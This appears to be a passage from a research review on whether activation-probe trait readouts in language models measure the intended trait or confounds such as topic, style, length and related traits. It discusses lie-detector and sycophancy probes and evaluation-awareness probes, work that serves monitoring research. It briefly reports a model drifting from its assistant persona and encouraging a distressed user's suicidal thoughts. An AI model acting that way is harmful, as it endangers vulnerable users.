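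Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that probes trained on contrasting instructions capture the intent to deceive, not the content of particular lies. In their experiments, the choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. Contrasting instructions have the advantage of keeping the subject matter constant. But a model told to lie is following an instruction when it lies, so such a probe could be detecting obedience instead of an intent to deceive.

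A more direct test would vary topic and behaviour independently. For cruelty, it would need cruel and sympathetic replies on each of two topics, such as torture and baking. A good score would separate cruel from sympathetic replies within each topic and change little between topics. None of these studies reports such a test for a character trait.

### Editing one attribute at a time

Klein's study comes closest to testing this, although its targets are sentiment, occupation and toxicity. The earlier comparison of T with T + αN showed that two scores can both reach an AUROC of 1 when only one is unaffected by a nuisance attribute. Klein measured how often this happens with real models by editing texts so that only the nuisance attribute changed.

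The study has four main settings. In restaurant reviews, the target is the opinion of the service and the nuisance is the opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance is gender. The other two settings use Amazon reviews, with negative opinion as the target and either negation or first-person wording as the nuisance.

People had already written the edits for the restaurant reviews. For the other texts, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names, or replaced phrases, such as "doesn't work" with "fails" and "Would recommend" with "I would recommend". Klein kept an edit only if two judge models accepted it, although agreement between the judges was only poor to moderate. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how far scores move when neither attribute changes.

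For each setting, Klein built 70 standard probes in Qwen2.5-7B and 70 in Gemma 2 9B. They covered seven layers and three methods, including the difference of means. In the most demanding condition, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts. The table covers probes from this condition whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. It gives the shift from a nuisance edit as a fraction of the gap between the two target classes:

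| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative opinion | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Equally accurate probes can differ several-fold in how much they respond to something they aren't meant to measure. In Qwen, rewriting only the remarks about food moved some probes' service scores most of the way to the opposite class. Placebo edits had a median effect of 0.01 to 0.06.

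A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict its nuisance sensitivity. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Checking that a probe responded to its target did not identify the sensitive probes either. All the most accurate service probes responded fully when the opinion of the service changed, but their response to a change in the opinion of the food ranged from almost nothing to nearly as large as their response to the service change.

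Negation is more common in negative Amazon reviews than in positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. Yet in the two Amazon settings, where the training data tied each of these nuisances to negative opinion, probes responded more to first-person wording than to negation. An analyst therefore can't dismiss a topic because it has no natural connection to the trait. If the contrast set links the two, the direction can respond to the topic too.

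Klein's toxicity test comes closest to testing whether a probe tracks topic. The nuisance variable was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. When these mentions were correlated with toxicity in the training data, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. Klein reports this setting only in an appendix because the judges rejected most of the edits. Swapping one group for another often changed what the comment claimed.

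### How much better design can repair

Training on texts in which target and nuisance were unrelated removed most of the consistent shift. The remaining shift was within 0.08 of zero for the most accurate probes in the biographies and both Amazon settings. In the restaurant reviews, the shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen, and individual scores still moved noticeably in both directions.

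Overlap between directions explains part of what remained. The directions for service and food had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83, which roughly predicted how much the difference of means responded to food. Logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates the classes, picked up much less of the overlap. This matters because trait readouts usually rely on the difference of means.

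Analysts who can't balance their texts have two other options. One is to choose among probes by their AUROC on conflict cases, where the usual pairing is reversed, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. The other is erasure, which estimates the direction along which the nuisance varies within each target class and removes it before training the probe. Both require nuisance labels, but neither requires edited texts. The table shows the sensitivity of the selected probe, with Qwen first and Gemma second:

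| Setting | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by conflict cases | Conflict cases, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Opinion and negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Opinion and first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

The average loss of AUROC was at most 0.012 without erased probes and 0.007 with them. For toxicity in Qwen, the full procedure cut sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.15, with a larger AUROC loss of 0.034.

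These results support a third view, that readouts are unreliable by default but can be improved. Much of the fault lies in the contrast set and the method of building the direction, and analysts can change both. Klein concludes that a valid measurement must pass such tests, but that passing them doesn't establish validity. The tests also cover only nuisances that the analyst has thought of, and only text that the model reads. To test a cruelty readout this way, an analyst would need kind replies about torture and cruel replies about harmless subjects, and ordinary wrappers may rarely produce either.

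von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar fault in probes for truth and deception, and repaired it in a similar way. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as a persona who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. Most existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones well in Llama 3.3 70B. However, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so the prompt alone gave the answer away. When the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt, the AUROC of their version of the Apollo probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

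One likely reason is that the probes had learned to detect instruction-following. In another test, the instructions required an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong answer was in square ones. All but one of the existing probes ranked the wrong answer above the correct one, and the exception ranked answers in the wrong order in several other tests. These results weaken the claim by Natarajan and colleagues that contrasting instructions capture intent.

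von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe that included questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.976 with the shared persona prompt. It also scored 1.000 on their tests for specific confounders, though that is less impressive because they had designed the training data with those confounders in mind. Their results for Gemma 4 31B show why a fixed list of tests isn't enough. One older probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly, then scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

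### When the subject of a conversation moves the score

Scores change with the subject of a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* used three language models to play users talking to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The tested models stayed close to their usual assistant persona when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

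The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's score. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the score near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience lowered it.

A direct effect of topic could also produce the change that the researchers interpret as persona drift. They built the axis by contrasting ordinary assistant replies with replies from characters such as bards and ghosts, who probably talk more about feelings and inner life. Philosophical conversations tend to use the same vocabulary. The latest message also explained only about 10% of the variance in the change in score from one reply to the next. We would expect this if each reply's score mostly depended on that reply's topic and the topic rarely changed within a conversation.

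Still, topic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B's activations drifted along the axis, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within the normal range reduced this behaviour. The score therefore seems to partly reflect conduct, but we can't tell how much of the average difference between therapy and coding comes from conduct rather than topic.

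Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, found topic effects in individual neurons, the units in the second step of each layer. They asked Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B questions on 30 topics, using prompts for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait. They counted a neuron as a persona neuron for a topic if it was active at least about 10 percentage points more often under one prompt than the other. In a simplified map of these neurons' activity, similar topics lay close together, but the largest distances between topics within one trait were comparable to the distances between traits.

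Wei and colleagues conclude that a model's personality depends on the situation, much as a person's does. They cite Mischel and Shoda's theory that each person's behaviour varies between situations in a characteristic pattern. For example, someone may be consistently patient with children and impatient with colleagues. On this view, a readout that gave the same score for every topic would miss part of the trait.

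The map is weak evidence for this because it shows how often the selected neurons were active, not how much the personality prompt changed their activity. Neurons that respond to both personality and topic would separate topics even if the model's personality never varied. Replies also clustered by topic, but the researchers used a method that looks for directions separating labelled groups.

Their steering results are more relevant because they suggest that some persona neurons depend on the situation, although the effect looks small. Choosing neurons to suit the topic gave an average score of 9.59 on PersonalityBench, against 9.43 for an earlier neuron method. Almost all the gain came from openness, and scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness were lower. On the researchers' own benchmark, which covers all 30 topics, the method did slightly better on all five traits.

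### Separating a varying disposition from a topic effect

A model may really be more sycophantic about poetry than about arithmetic, so a difference in scores between topics doesn't prove that the readout is faulty. A stable pattern across topics doesn't prove that the disposition is real either, because a topic effect would be just as stable. Distinguishing a real difference in the trait from a topic effect requires an independent measure of how strongly each reply shows the trait.

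Suppose that s is the readout's score for a reply on topic k, and b is a rating of the trait in that reply by people who haven't seen the score:

$$s = a_k + \beta b + e$$

Here β is the increase in score for each rating point within a topic, a_k is the part of the score that belongs to the topic itself, and e is the remaining error. The average difference between two topics is then

$$\bar s_1 - \bar s_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + \beta\,(\bar b_1 - \bar b_2)$$

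Suppose a sycophancy score averages 3.0 for replies about poetry and 1.0 for replies about arithmetic, and the replies' average sycophancy ratings are 60 and 20. If each rating point adds 0.03 to the score within a topic, the difference in behaviour accounts for 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 of the 2-point gap. The other 0.8 is a topic effect.

This calculation has three weak points. Random error in the ratings makes β look too small, which exaggerates the topic effect when the topic with more of the behaviour also has the higher score. The ratings may also depend on topic, for instance if raters expect praise in a discussion of poetry and overlook it. The equation also assumes that β is the same for every topic. If it isn't, a one-point difference in score corresponds to a different amount of behaviour in each topic.

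Another check takes less work because it doesn't require rating the model's own replies. The analyst collects replies that people have written on each topic and judged free of the trait, then scores them with the readout as if the model had written them. The model's disposition didn't influence these replies, so consistent differences in score between topics must come from the texts or from how the model represents them.

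## Effects of register, writing style and length

Two replies on the same topic can show a trait equally strongly but be written very differently, for example as a chatty first-person paragraph and a terse list. If a readout scores them differently, it is measuring the writing as well as the trait. Trait directions are especially prone to this problem because a wrapper that makes a model play a character usually also changes how the model writes, as it did for the bold and cautious replies about deadlines.

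### One model in four registers

Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 3,200 of their two-option scenarios, 40 for each of 20 behaviours in each of four registers. In the first-person register, the model says what it would do in an everyday situation. In one advice register, it advises a user on daily life, and in the other it recommends a strategy for a task. In the task register, it does the task itself. For tidiness, a first-person scenario might involve a jumbled spice cabinet, and a task scenario might involve a page of messy incident notes. A model's score for each behaviour is the share of scenarios in which it picks the option that shows that behaviour. The 20 scores in a register form the model's profile for that register.

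Within a register, profiles from two random halves of the scenarios correlated at 0.933. Between registers, the correlation averaged 0.76 across nine models and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. The two advice registers were the most alike, at 0.89, while first-person choices and tasks correlated at 0.63. Noise explains little of the gap between the within-register and between-register correlations, since correcting the between-register average for the reliability of the full profiles raises it only to about 0.79.

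Liu and colleagues also report that a behaviour's rate differed by an average of 23.4 percentage points between its highest and lowest register. That figure is harder to interpret because some of the gap could be chance. With 40 scenarios and a rate near 20%, the standard error is about 6 points, so four registers with identical true rates would still show a gap of about 13 points. The scenarios also differ in subject between registers, so some of the remaining gap may come from subject matter rather than register.

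These results concern choices rather than activations, but they affect what an auditor should expect from a readout. If a model is tidy with documents and untidy with spices, a tidiness score that stayed the same across registers would be wrong. A score measured only on first-person conversation would also poorly predict the model's behavior as an agent.

A direction built in one register does carry over to the others when used for steering. Liu and colleagues built directions from first-person rationales and pushed seven models both ways along them. The difference in choice rates between the two pushes averaged 79.6 points in the first-person register, 71.6 and 73.8 in the advice registers and 67.4 on tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop, from 81.4 to 60.0. Option A always represented the same end of the scale, so a direction that only made the model more likely to answer "A" would also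 carry over. This explanation is less likely because the texts used to build the directions contained no lettered options.

Trait scores may not be comparable between registers even if steering with the same vector works in both. Suppose that replies giving advice project 3 units higher than first-person replies, with or without the trait, and that the trait also adds 3 units. Steering adds the same vector in both registers and could work equally well in both. But advice without the trait would get the same score as a first-person reply with it.

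### Reaching the right choice for the wrong reason

The grocery scenario shows how style can get into a direction even when the choices look right. Llama-3.1-8B chose to sort the bags without steering, and to leave them as they were under both the direction built from rationales and the one built from replies. The intended behaviour was a preference for improvising, but only the rationale direction made the model sound spontaneous. Under the reply direction, its answer sounded indifferent and said that having to dig through the bags later was not "a big deal". Liu and colleagues call this trait drift, where the model makes the target choice but expresses a different trait.

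They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, to see what each direction contained. The rationale direction aligned with a feature that activates on improvising, and the reply direction aligned with one that activates on dismissive remarks such as "I don't care".

Other behaviours drifted in other ways. In a scenario about swinging into a river from a high platform, the rationale direction made the model weigh the danger and accept it, while the reply direction produced a breathless account of the jump with no decision. For insincerity, the rationale direction made the model praise a professor's paper to get a recommendation letter. The reply direction made it promise honest feedback and then gush, "You're a genius", but the flattery no longer had a purpose. These are single generations, so they show that drift happens but not how often.

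The problem occurred even though the instructions to Claude ruled out lazy or irresponsible replies and the researchers reviewed the contrast texts by hand, possibly because the replies stated only an action. For example, leaving groceries in their bags is compatible with spontaneity, laziness or being busy, and the model may represent the action together with whichever of these usually goes with it in ordinary text.

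The two kinds of direction have a cosine of 0.37, so one accounts for only about 14% of the other's squared length. Most trait recipes average over the reply, which makes them closer to the version that drifted. But ordinary replies often include reasons as well as actions, and Liu and colleagues tested steering, not scores. An analyst could check whether a readout drifts by scoring replies that reach the same choice for different reasons. For example, a tidiness readout should separate someone who enjoys improvising from someone who doesn't care, if the analyst wants to measure that difference.

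### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

Moskvoretskii and colleagues varied the form of the text instead. They computed three directions for evil, one each from descriptions ("If Alex found his neighbor's wallet"), short everyday dialogues that stop just before Alex speaks, and stories that the model continues. For the dialogues and stories, example texts in the prompt established Alex's character. The cosines between the three directions were all below 0.5 in OLMo-3-7B, and they were also low in Apertus-8B.

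Each direction was then used on all three forms. The table gives the steering effect in points on the judge's 100-point scale, with OLMo-3 first and Apertus second:

| Direction built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 / 25.9 | 21.5 / 14.5 | 6.7 / 14.8 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 / 12.7 | 18.8 / 18.6 | 3.7 / 5.3 |
| Stories | 7.7 / 23.0 | 25.5 / 11.1 | 5.8 / 21.3 |

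Every effect was positive, but the dialogue direction barely affected stories, and in OLMo-3 that effect was not statistically significant. In Apertus, each form responded most strongly to the direction built from it, but in OLMo-3 the story direction steered dialogues better than the dialogue direction did.

Steering can succeed despite low cosines between directions if the directions share a component. Suppose each direction has length one and is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its form, with all these parts mutually orthogonal. The cosine between two directions then equals the squared length of the shared part. At a cosine of 0.45, the shared part has length √0.45 ≈ 0.67 and the specific part √0.55 ≈ 0.74.

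A push along any of the three directions therefore delivers two thirds of a full push along the shared part, which may be enough to make the text more evil. The specific part comes along too, but it does no visible harm unless it changes the judge's rating or makes the text incoherent. A readout is less forgiving:

$$s(x) = 0.67\,p_{\text{shared}}(x) + 0.74\,p_{\text{form}}(x)$$

Here the two p terms are the text's projections onto the shared and form-specific parts, each rescaled to length one. The form-specific part has slightly more weight than the shared one. Its effect on the score also depends on how much the texts vary along it, and steering can't measure that variation.

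Averaging the three directions with equal weight would cancel some of this. In the same simple model, the cosine between the average and the shared part is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.45}{1 + 2 \times 0.45}} \approx 0.84$$

compared with 0.67 for a single direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did try a combined direction, which steered OLMo-3 about as well as the best single one. They pooled the replies, however, and 72% of the description pairs had passed the filter against 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues, so descriptions probably dominated the pool. They also didn't test it as a readout.

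The form-specific parts may reflect more than form, because GPT-5.1 helped write the example dialogues while a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed drafted the stories. The directions also produced different kinds of evil. In OLMo-3, steering with the description direction produced more characters who lash out when their pride is hurt, while the dialogue direction produced more who do harm for an ideal. These differences may not generalise, since sadism was rare with the dialogue direction in OLMo-3 but more common with it in Apertus. The comparison also covers only one trait, because writing the extra prompts took so much work.

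### Attention heads that carry style

If a persona were mostly a way of writing, a readout that followed style would be measuring what it should. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this view of personas. Each layer's attention step consists of several attention heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way. The researchers built directions for six traits, including evil, sycophancy, passion and helplessness, and calculated how much each head contributed to them. In each model, the same three heads stood out for every trait. These heads, which they named Style Modulation Heads, were in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B.

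Izawa and colleagues checked that the heads mattered by prompting Qwen to show each trait and switching off the highest-scoring heads, starting with those in layer 20. Trait scores fell sharply, while switching off random heads caused no such drop. Coherence and general knowledge stayed stable, and instruction following declined only when the researchers also switched off heads in a third layer.

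This is good evidence that a few heads help a model adopt a persona, but weaker evidence that they carry style. The style label is based largely on what survived without the heads, and they could carry something that is neither style nor factual knowledge. Since the traits came from system prompts, the heads may simply bring the character description into the reply. That would also explain why the same heads served six very different traits. Changing formality while keeping the trait fixed would help distinguish the two explanations.

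When Izawa and colleagues amplified safety-related traits through these heads, knowledge and instruction following sometimes declined more than with ordinary steering. They conclude that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts". In two larger models, such heads were spread over several layers.

In Qwen, the trait directions changed sharply after the attention step of layer 20, the layer that many studies read, and then stayed stable. A trait score taken after that step therefore includes whatever the layer's attention heads contribute, and some of that may be common to all six traits.

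Measuring the overlap with style directly requires more than one example of style. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an early comparison that used the same pair of style instructions, formal and casual, in every subject area. Style looked almost identical across areas because the contrast never changed. To make the comparison fairer, the later version uses 12 style pairs, including terse and florid, and 12 pairs of persona descriptions matched for length. Style still overlapped with itself across areas more than persona did.

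How much a trait readout can acceptably overlap with style depends on the trait. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) crossed assigned personalities with emotional, rational and unspecified styles and measured the Big Five traits in the output. Openness depended mainly on the assigned personality, whereas style also had a substantial effect on extraversion. A lively style is arguably part of being extraverted, though few people would call it part of being evil. Removing every trace of it from an extraversion readout could therefore make the readout worse.

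### Testing a readout with other words

Rewording a text while keeping its meaning is the simplest test for dependence on particular words. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, applied it to individual features from a sparse autoencoder in an 8-billion-parameter model, one feature for each Big Five trait. For each trait, they had 500 pairs of sentences that described the same situation and then a high-trait or low-trait reaction. They counted how many sentences on each side activated the feature, then rewrote the pairs with different vocabulary and syntax and counted again:

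| Trait | Original: high / low | Gap | Reworded: high / low | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 157 | 224 / 64 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 316 | 349 / 20 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 319 | 446 / 148 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 274 | 252 / 101 | 151 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 132 | 208 / 113 | 95 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features capture meaning beyond wording, because every gap stayed above 80, the minimum they had required when selecting features. This conclusion seems fair for agreeableness and conscientiousness. But the neuroticism gap shrank by 45% and the openness gap by 28%, so those features depended substantially on how the original sentences were written, even though they stayed above the minimum.

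The conscientiousness feature fired mostly on full stops, but low-trait sentences, which also end in full stops, rarely activated it. The model probably summarises the preceding clause at the full stop. Rewording a sentence would then affect the feature little, because the feature doesn't depend on any one word.

Rewording did not change the register. In the published examples, both versions of a reaction describe the trait in the first person, such as offering "warm, empathetic support". A feature could pass this rewording test and still miss agreeableness in a model that fixes someone's code without describing the trait. Single features also differ from difference-of-means directions, although the same test would work for those.

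A classifier that sees only the text also indicates how much wording alone can explain. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compares such classifiers with activation probes for finding the sentences in a model's reasoning that lead it to agree with the user. The probe was 15.2 percentage points more accurate for Llama-8B, but the text classifier was 8.7 points more accurate for Falcon-H1R. The paper attributes Llama's gap to an internal shift that the text doesn't show. A stronger text classifier might narrow that gap, so the result shows only that the probe found more than this classifier did.

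### Why length changes a score

Even if every token has the same expected score in short and long replies, averages over short replies vary more. Let σ be the standard deviation of the token scores, and suppose that any two tokens in a reply correlate at ρ. The variance of the average over n tokens is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

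If the tokens were independent, the variance of the average would fall towards zero as replies got longer. If the correlation ρ between tokens is positive, the variance can't fall below ρσ². For σ = 4 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 1.74 at 10 tokens and 1.29 at 200, and its lower limit is 1.26. The remaining variation is what all tokens in a reply share. That includes the trait, but also any style that runs through the whole reply, so longer texts don't remove a style effect.

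The extra spread matters when an auditor uses a fixed threshold. Suppose the average score is 0, scores are normally distributed and the auditor flags replies above 3. The auditor would flag about 4.3% of the 10-token replies, compared with 1.0% of the 200-token ones, although neither group shows more of the trait. A list of the highest-scoring replies would contain too many short ones for the same reason.

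Some analysts take the maximum over tokens instead, so that a short passage doesn't disappear in the average. The earlier example of a 200-token reply with one flattering sentence had an average of only 0.5, but its maximum is 5. The problem is that adding tokens can raise a maximum but never lower it. If a token's score consists of a part shared by the whole reply and an independent part, both normally distributed, the expected maximum is

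$$E[\max_t s_t] = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_n$$

where mₙ is the expected largest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.75 for 200. With the same numbers as before, length affects the scores as follows:

| Tokens | Standard deviation of average | Averages above 3 | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.74 | 4.3% | 5.8 |
| 50 | 1.37 | 1.5% | 8.5 |
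| 200 | 1.29 | 1.0% | 10.4 |

Short replies produce more false alarms when the trait score is an average, while long replies produce more when it is a maximum.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise that averages the scores within a sliding window and takes the highest average. With a 10-token window, the expected score in this example would rise from 0 for a 10-token reply to at least 2.2 for a 200-token reply, which is about half the rise in the plain maximum or a little more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) considers both the plain and the windowed maximum because probes that use a weighted average over tokens raised too many alarms on long inputs. Those probes look for harmful content, not traits.

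No method works best in every case. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares methods for scoring company-related text on environmental, social and governance content. Using the last token worked best for environmental content, while taking a maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance content. This maximum is taken separately for each number in the activation before projection, so the resulting scores behave somewhat differently from those in the table.

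The calculation assumes equal correlations between all tokens. In real text, nearby tokens probably correlate more strongly than distant ones, so the spread of the average would keep falling at greater reply lengths. Activations may also change with position. If one number in the activation rises by 0.01 with each token, its average is about 1.5 over a 300-token reply and 0.5 over a 100-token one. When the trait wrapper produces the longer replies, that difference becomes part of the direction. Using only the first 100 tokens of every reply would prevent this but miss any part of the trait that appears later.

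### What tests of length have found

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that replies with a persona were systematically longer than replies without one, most of all in Qwen models. The paper treats length as a mediator, one of the routes by which a persona affects the outcome, rather than as an outside influence to remove. Adjusting for length barely changed the estimated effect of a persona on instruction following.

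The relationship between reply length and sycophancy varies with context. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found a weak positive correlation (0.178) between length and sycophancy ratings across 1,200 replies from Gemini models. The correlation rose to 0.548 when users appealed to authority but was −0.163 when they sought praise for themselves, because the most sycophantic replies in that case were short and effusive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which training a model to be warmer made it more sycophantic and shortened its replies from 877 to 734 characters. A correction that assumes sycophantic replies are long would therefore make some scores less accurate.

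None of the studies discussed here measured how changing the length of replies affects a trait score when the trait itself is held fixed. The closest evidence comes from work on evaluation awareness, where prompt length alone distinguished evaluation prompts from deployment prompts much less well than the activation direction did. However, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts their probe classified as deployment tended to be slightly shorter.

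*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested a difference-of-means probe for dubious research methods in OLMo 3.1 32B. Dubious claims were shorter than plausible ones in all three subject areas, by 5 to 41 tokens on average, and length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81. The researchers estimated the direction along which activations varied with length and removed it before building the probe. The probe's average AUROC in new subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79, a loss of almost a third of its margin over guessing. The probe therefore relied on more than this length direction. Some of the loss could be real signal, because removing a direction also removes anything else that lies along it.

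A strong correlation with length can also be misleading. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, examined a method that ranks attention heads by how strongly they seem to contribute to social bias. In Qwen2.5-7B, the heads' bias scores correlated at −0.95 with scores computed from reply length alone, and several other checks also suggested that the bias scores reflected length. Alam then asked the same questions with four prompts, including one requesting a detailed explanation and one requesting a single short sentence. Across all four prompts, the heads' activity still varied with length. Among the short replies, however, length explained only 1% of the variance, while the biased and unbiased replies remained clearly different.

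The short replies averaged 10 tokens, which left little room for length to have an effect. Length can't explain the full pattern, because its correlation with the heads' activity ranged from −0.68 under one prompt to +0.22 under another. The prompt explained 64% of the variance. Within the short replies, Alam couldn't tell whether the heads responded to bias or merely to the name of a social group, because the two almost always occurred together.

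A similar experiment for a trait readout would use the same questions with prompts for short and long replies, both with and without the trait, and compare scores within each prompt. Cutting finished replies at 50, 100 and 200 tokens would take less compute. Because the model processes text from left to right, the activations before each cut stay the same, so the analyst can recalculate the averages without running the model again. A change in score could still mean the trait appears unevenly within the reply, so the shortened replies would also need new ratings.

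## Whether readouts can separate related traits

A readout can be unaffected by topic, style and length and still pick up the wrong trait. *PERSONA* reports a cosine of 0.601 between its directions for "nervous" and "careless". Suppose a model becomes more nervous but no more careless, and its average activation moves 5 units along the nervous direction. If both directions have length one and a cosine of 0.6, the carelessness score changes by

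$$\langle 5\,v_{\text{nervous}},\; v_{\text{careless}} \rangle = 5 \times 0.6 = 3$$

An auditor who runs only the carelessness readout would see the same rise if the model had moved 3 units along the carelessness direction itself.

A negative cosine between two trait directions can hide a change in one of the traits. Bhandari and colleagues found a cosine of −0.554 between the agreeableness and neuroticism directions. If a model's activations move 5 units along the agreeableness direction and 2.8 units along the neuroticism direction, the neuroticism score barely changes, because 2.8 − 5 × 0.554 is about 0.

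*PERSONA* attributes the overlap between "nervous" and "careless" to ordinary text, in which anxiety often appears alongside poor attention or clumsiness. Steering toward "nervous" alone raised behavioural ratings of carelessness 18% as much as ratings of nervousness. The same steering would raise the projection score for carelessness 60% as much as the score for nervousness, so the readout may exaggerate how careless the model becomes. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, though, because projections and behavioural ratings use different scales.

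### Small averages can hide large overlaps

Researchers disagree about whether trait directions are independent, as *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes in its review of ways to combine them. Bhandari and colleagues built Big Five directions from texts labelled high or low on each trait. The cosines between them were:

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
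|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.46 | |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.48 |

They conclude that the directions are "neither orthogonal nor independent". Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found a mean cosine of only 0.003 across all pairs of their 385 directions. *PERSONA* calls its directions approximately orthogonal despite the 0.601.

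Much of this conflict comes from averaging. The ten cosines in the table also average close to zero (0.01), because the four negative values for neuroticism cancel the six positive ones. Relabelling neuroticism as emotional stability would reverse those four signs and raise the mean to 0.39 without changing the model. The signs in Geng and colleagues' data are just as arbitrary, since turning a "warm–cold" scale into "cold–warm" reverses the sign of its cosine with every other trait.

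Squaring the cosines before averaging removes the signs. The root-mean-square cosine in the table is 0.42. Geng and colleagues don't give this figure, but it can be estimated from their participation ratio (PR), roughly the number of dimensions that the directions would fill if they were spread evenly. The ratio is 5.16. For n directions of equal length whose average is near zero, the mean squared cosine is about

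$$\overline{c^2} \approx \frac{n/\text{PR} - 1}{n-1} = \frac{385/5.16 - 1}{384} \approx 0.19$$

Its square root is 0.44, almost the same as for the Big Five directions. Near-synonyms among the 385 traits partly explain this value. Even so, a mean cosine of 0.003 doesn't show that a readout for one trait is unaffected by the others.

The amount of overlap also depends on the model. *Persona Non Grata* reports mean cosines between traits of 0.215 and 0.146 in two Qwen3.5 models, compared with 0.090 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.078 in Gemma-3-27B. These are also plain averages, so they may understate the overlap between particular traits.

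Another result from Bhandari and colleagues makes the overlap look larger than it is. In four models, three principal components captured 93% to 96% of the variance among the five directions. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which leaves the five directions spanning at most four dimensions. Three components would therefore capture 75% of the variance even if the five directions were equally long and at right angles to each other.

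### Why 24 fine-tuning directions all overlap

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) compares trait directions from 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned on a different trait. Each direction is the average change in activations from the original model over 50 neutral prompts, so the signs of the cosines between directions are not arbitrary. All 276 pairs had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, including pairs of traits that were opposites in behaviour.

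Much of this overlap comes from an axis that all the directions share, which accounted for 52% of each direction's length. Fine-tuning apparently changes a model in some of the same ways whatever the trait. Two directions that shared only this axis would have a cosine of 0.52², or about 0.27.

The method of construction explains why Geng and colleagues saw no such axis. Let m be the change that any fine-tuning produces, and let t₊ and t₋ be the changes specific to showing a trait and showing its opposite. A direction from the original model to one fine-tuned copy is m + t₊. The difference between two copies trained on opposite poles would be

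$$(m + t_+) - (m + t_-) = t_+ - t_-$$

Geng and colleagues subtracted the activations for one pole's replies from those for the other's, which cancelled anything that role-play added equally to both. The average of their 385 directions was only 6.8% as long as a typical direction, which suggests that little shared change remained. Contrasting sycophantic replies with the model's ordinary ones doesn't ensure this cancellation, because role-play may affect only the sycophantic replies.

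Centring, which subtracts the average direction from every direction, also makes the mean cosine small. The centred directions add up to zero, and if all n have the same length, their mean cosine is exactly −1/(n − 1), or about −0.04 for 24 directions, however closely some of the traits are related.

In a more informative check, Hunter and colleagues removed the shared axis and tested whether traits with opposite effects on behaviour pointed in opposite directions. These traits were no more opposed than random pairs. Of six groups of traits found in the models' behaviour, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. The model may not represent the other groups in this way, or neutral prompts may not elicit them enough.

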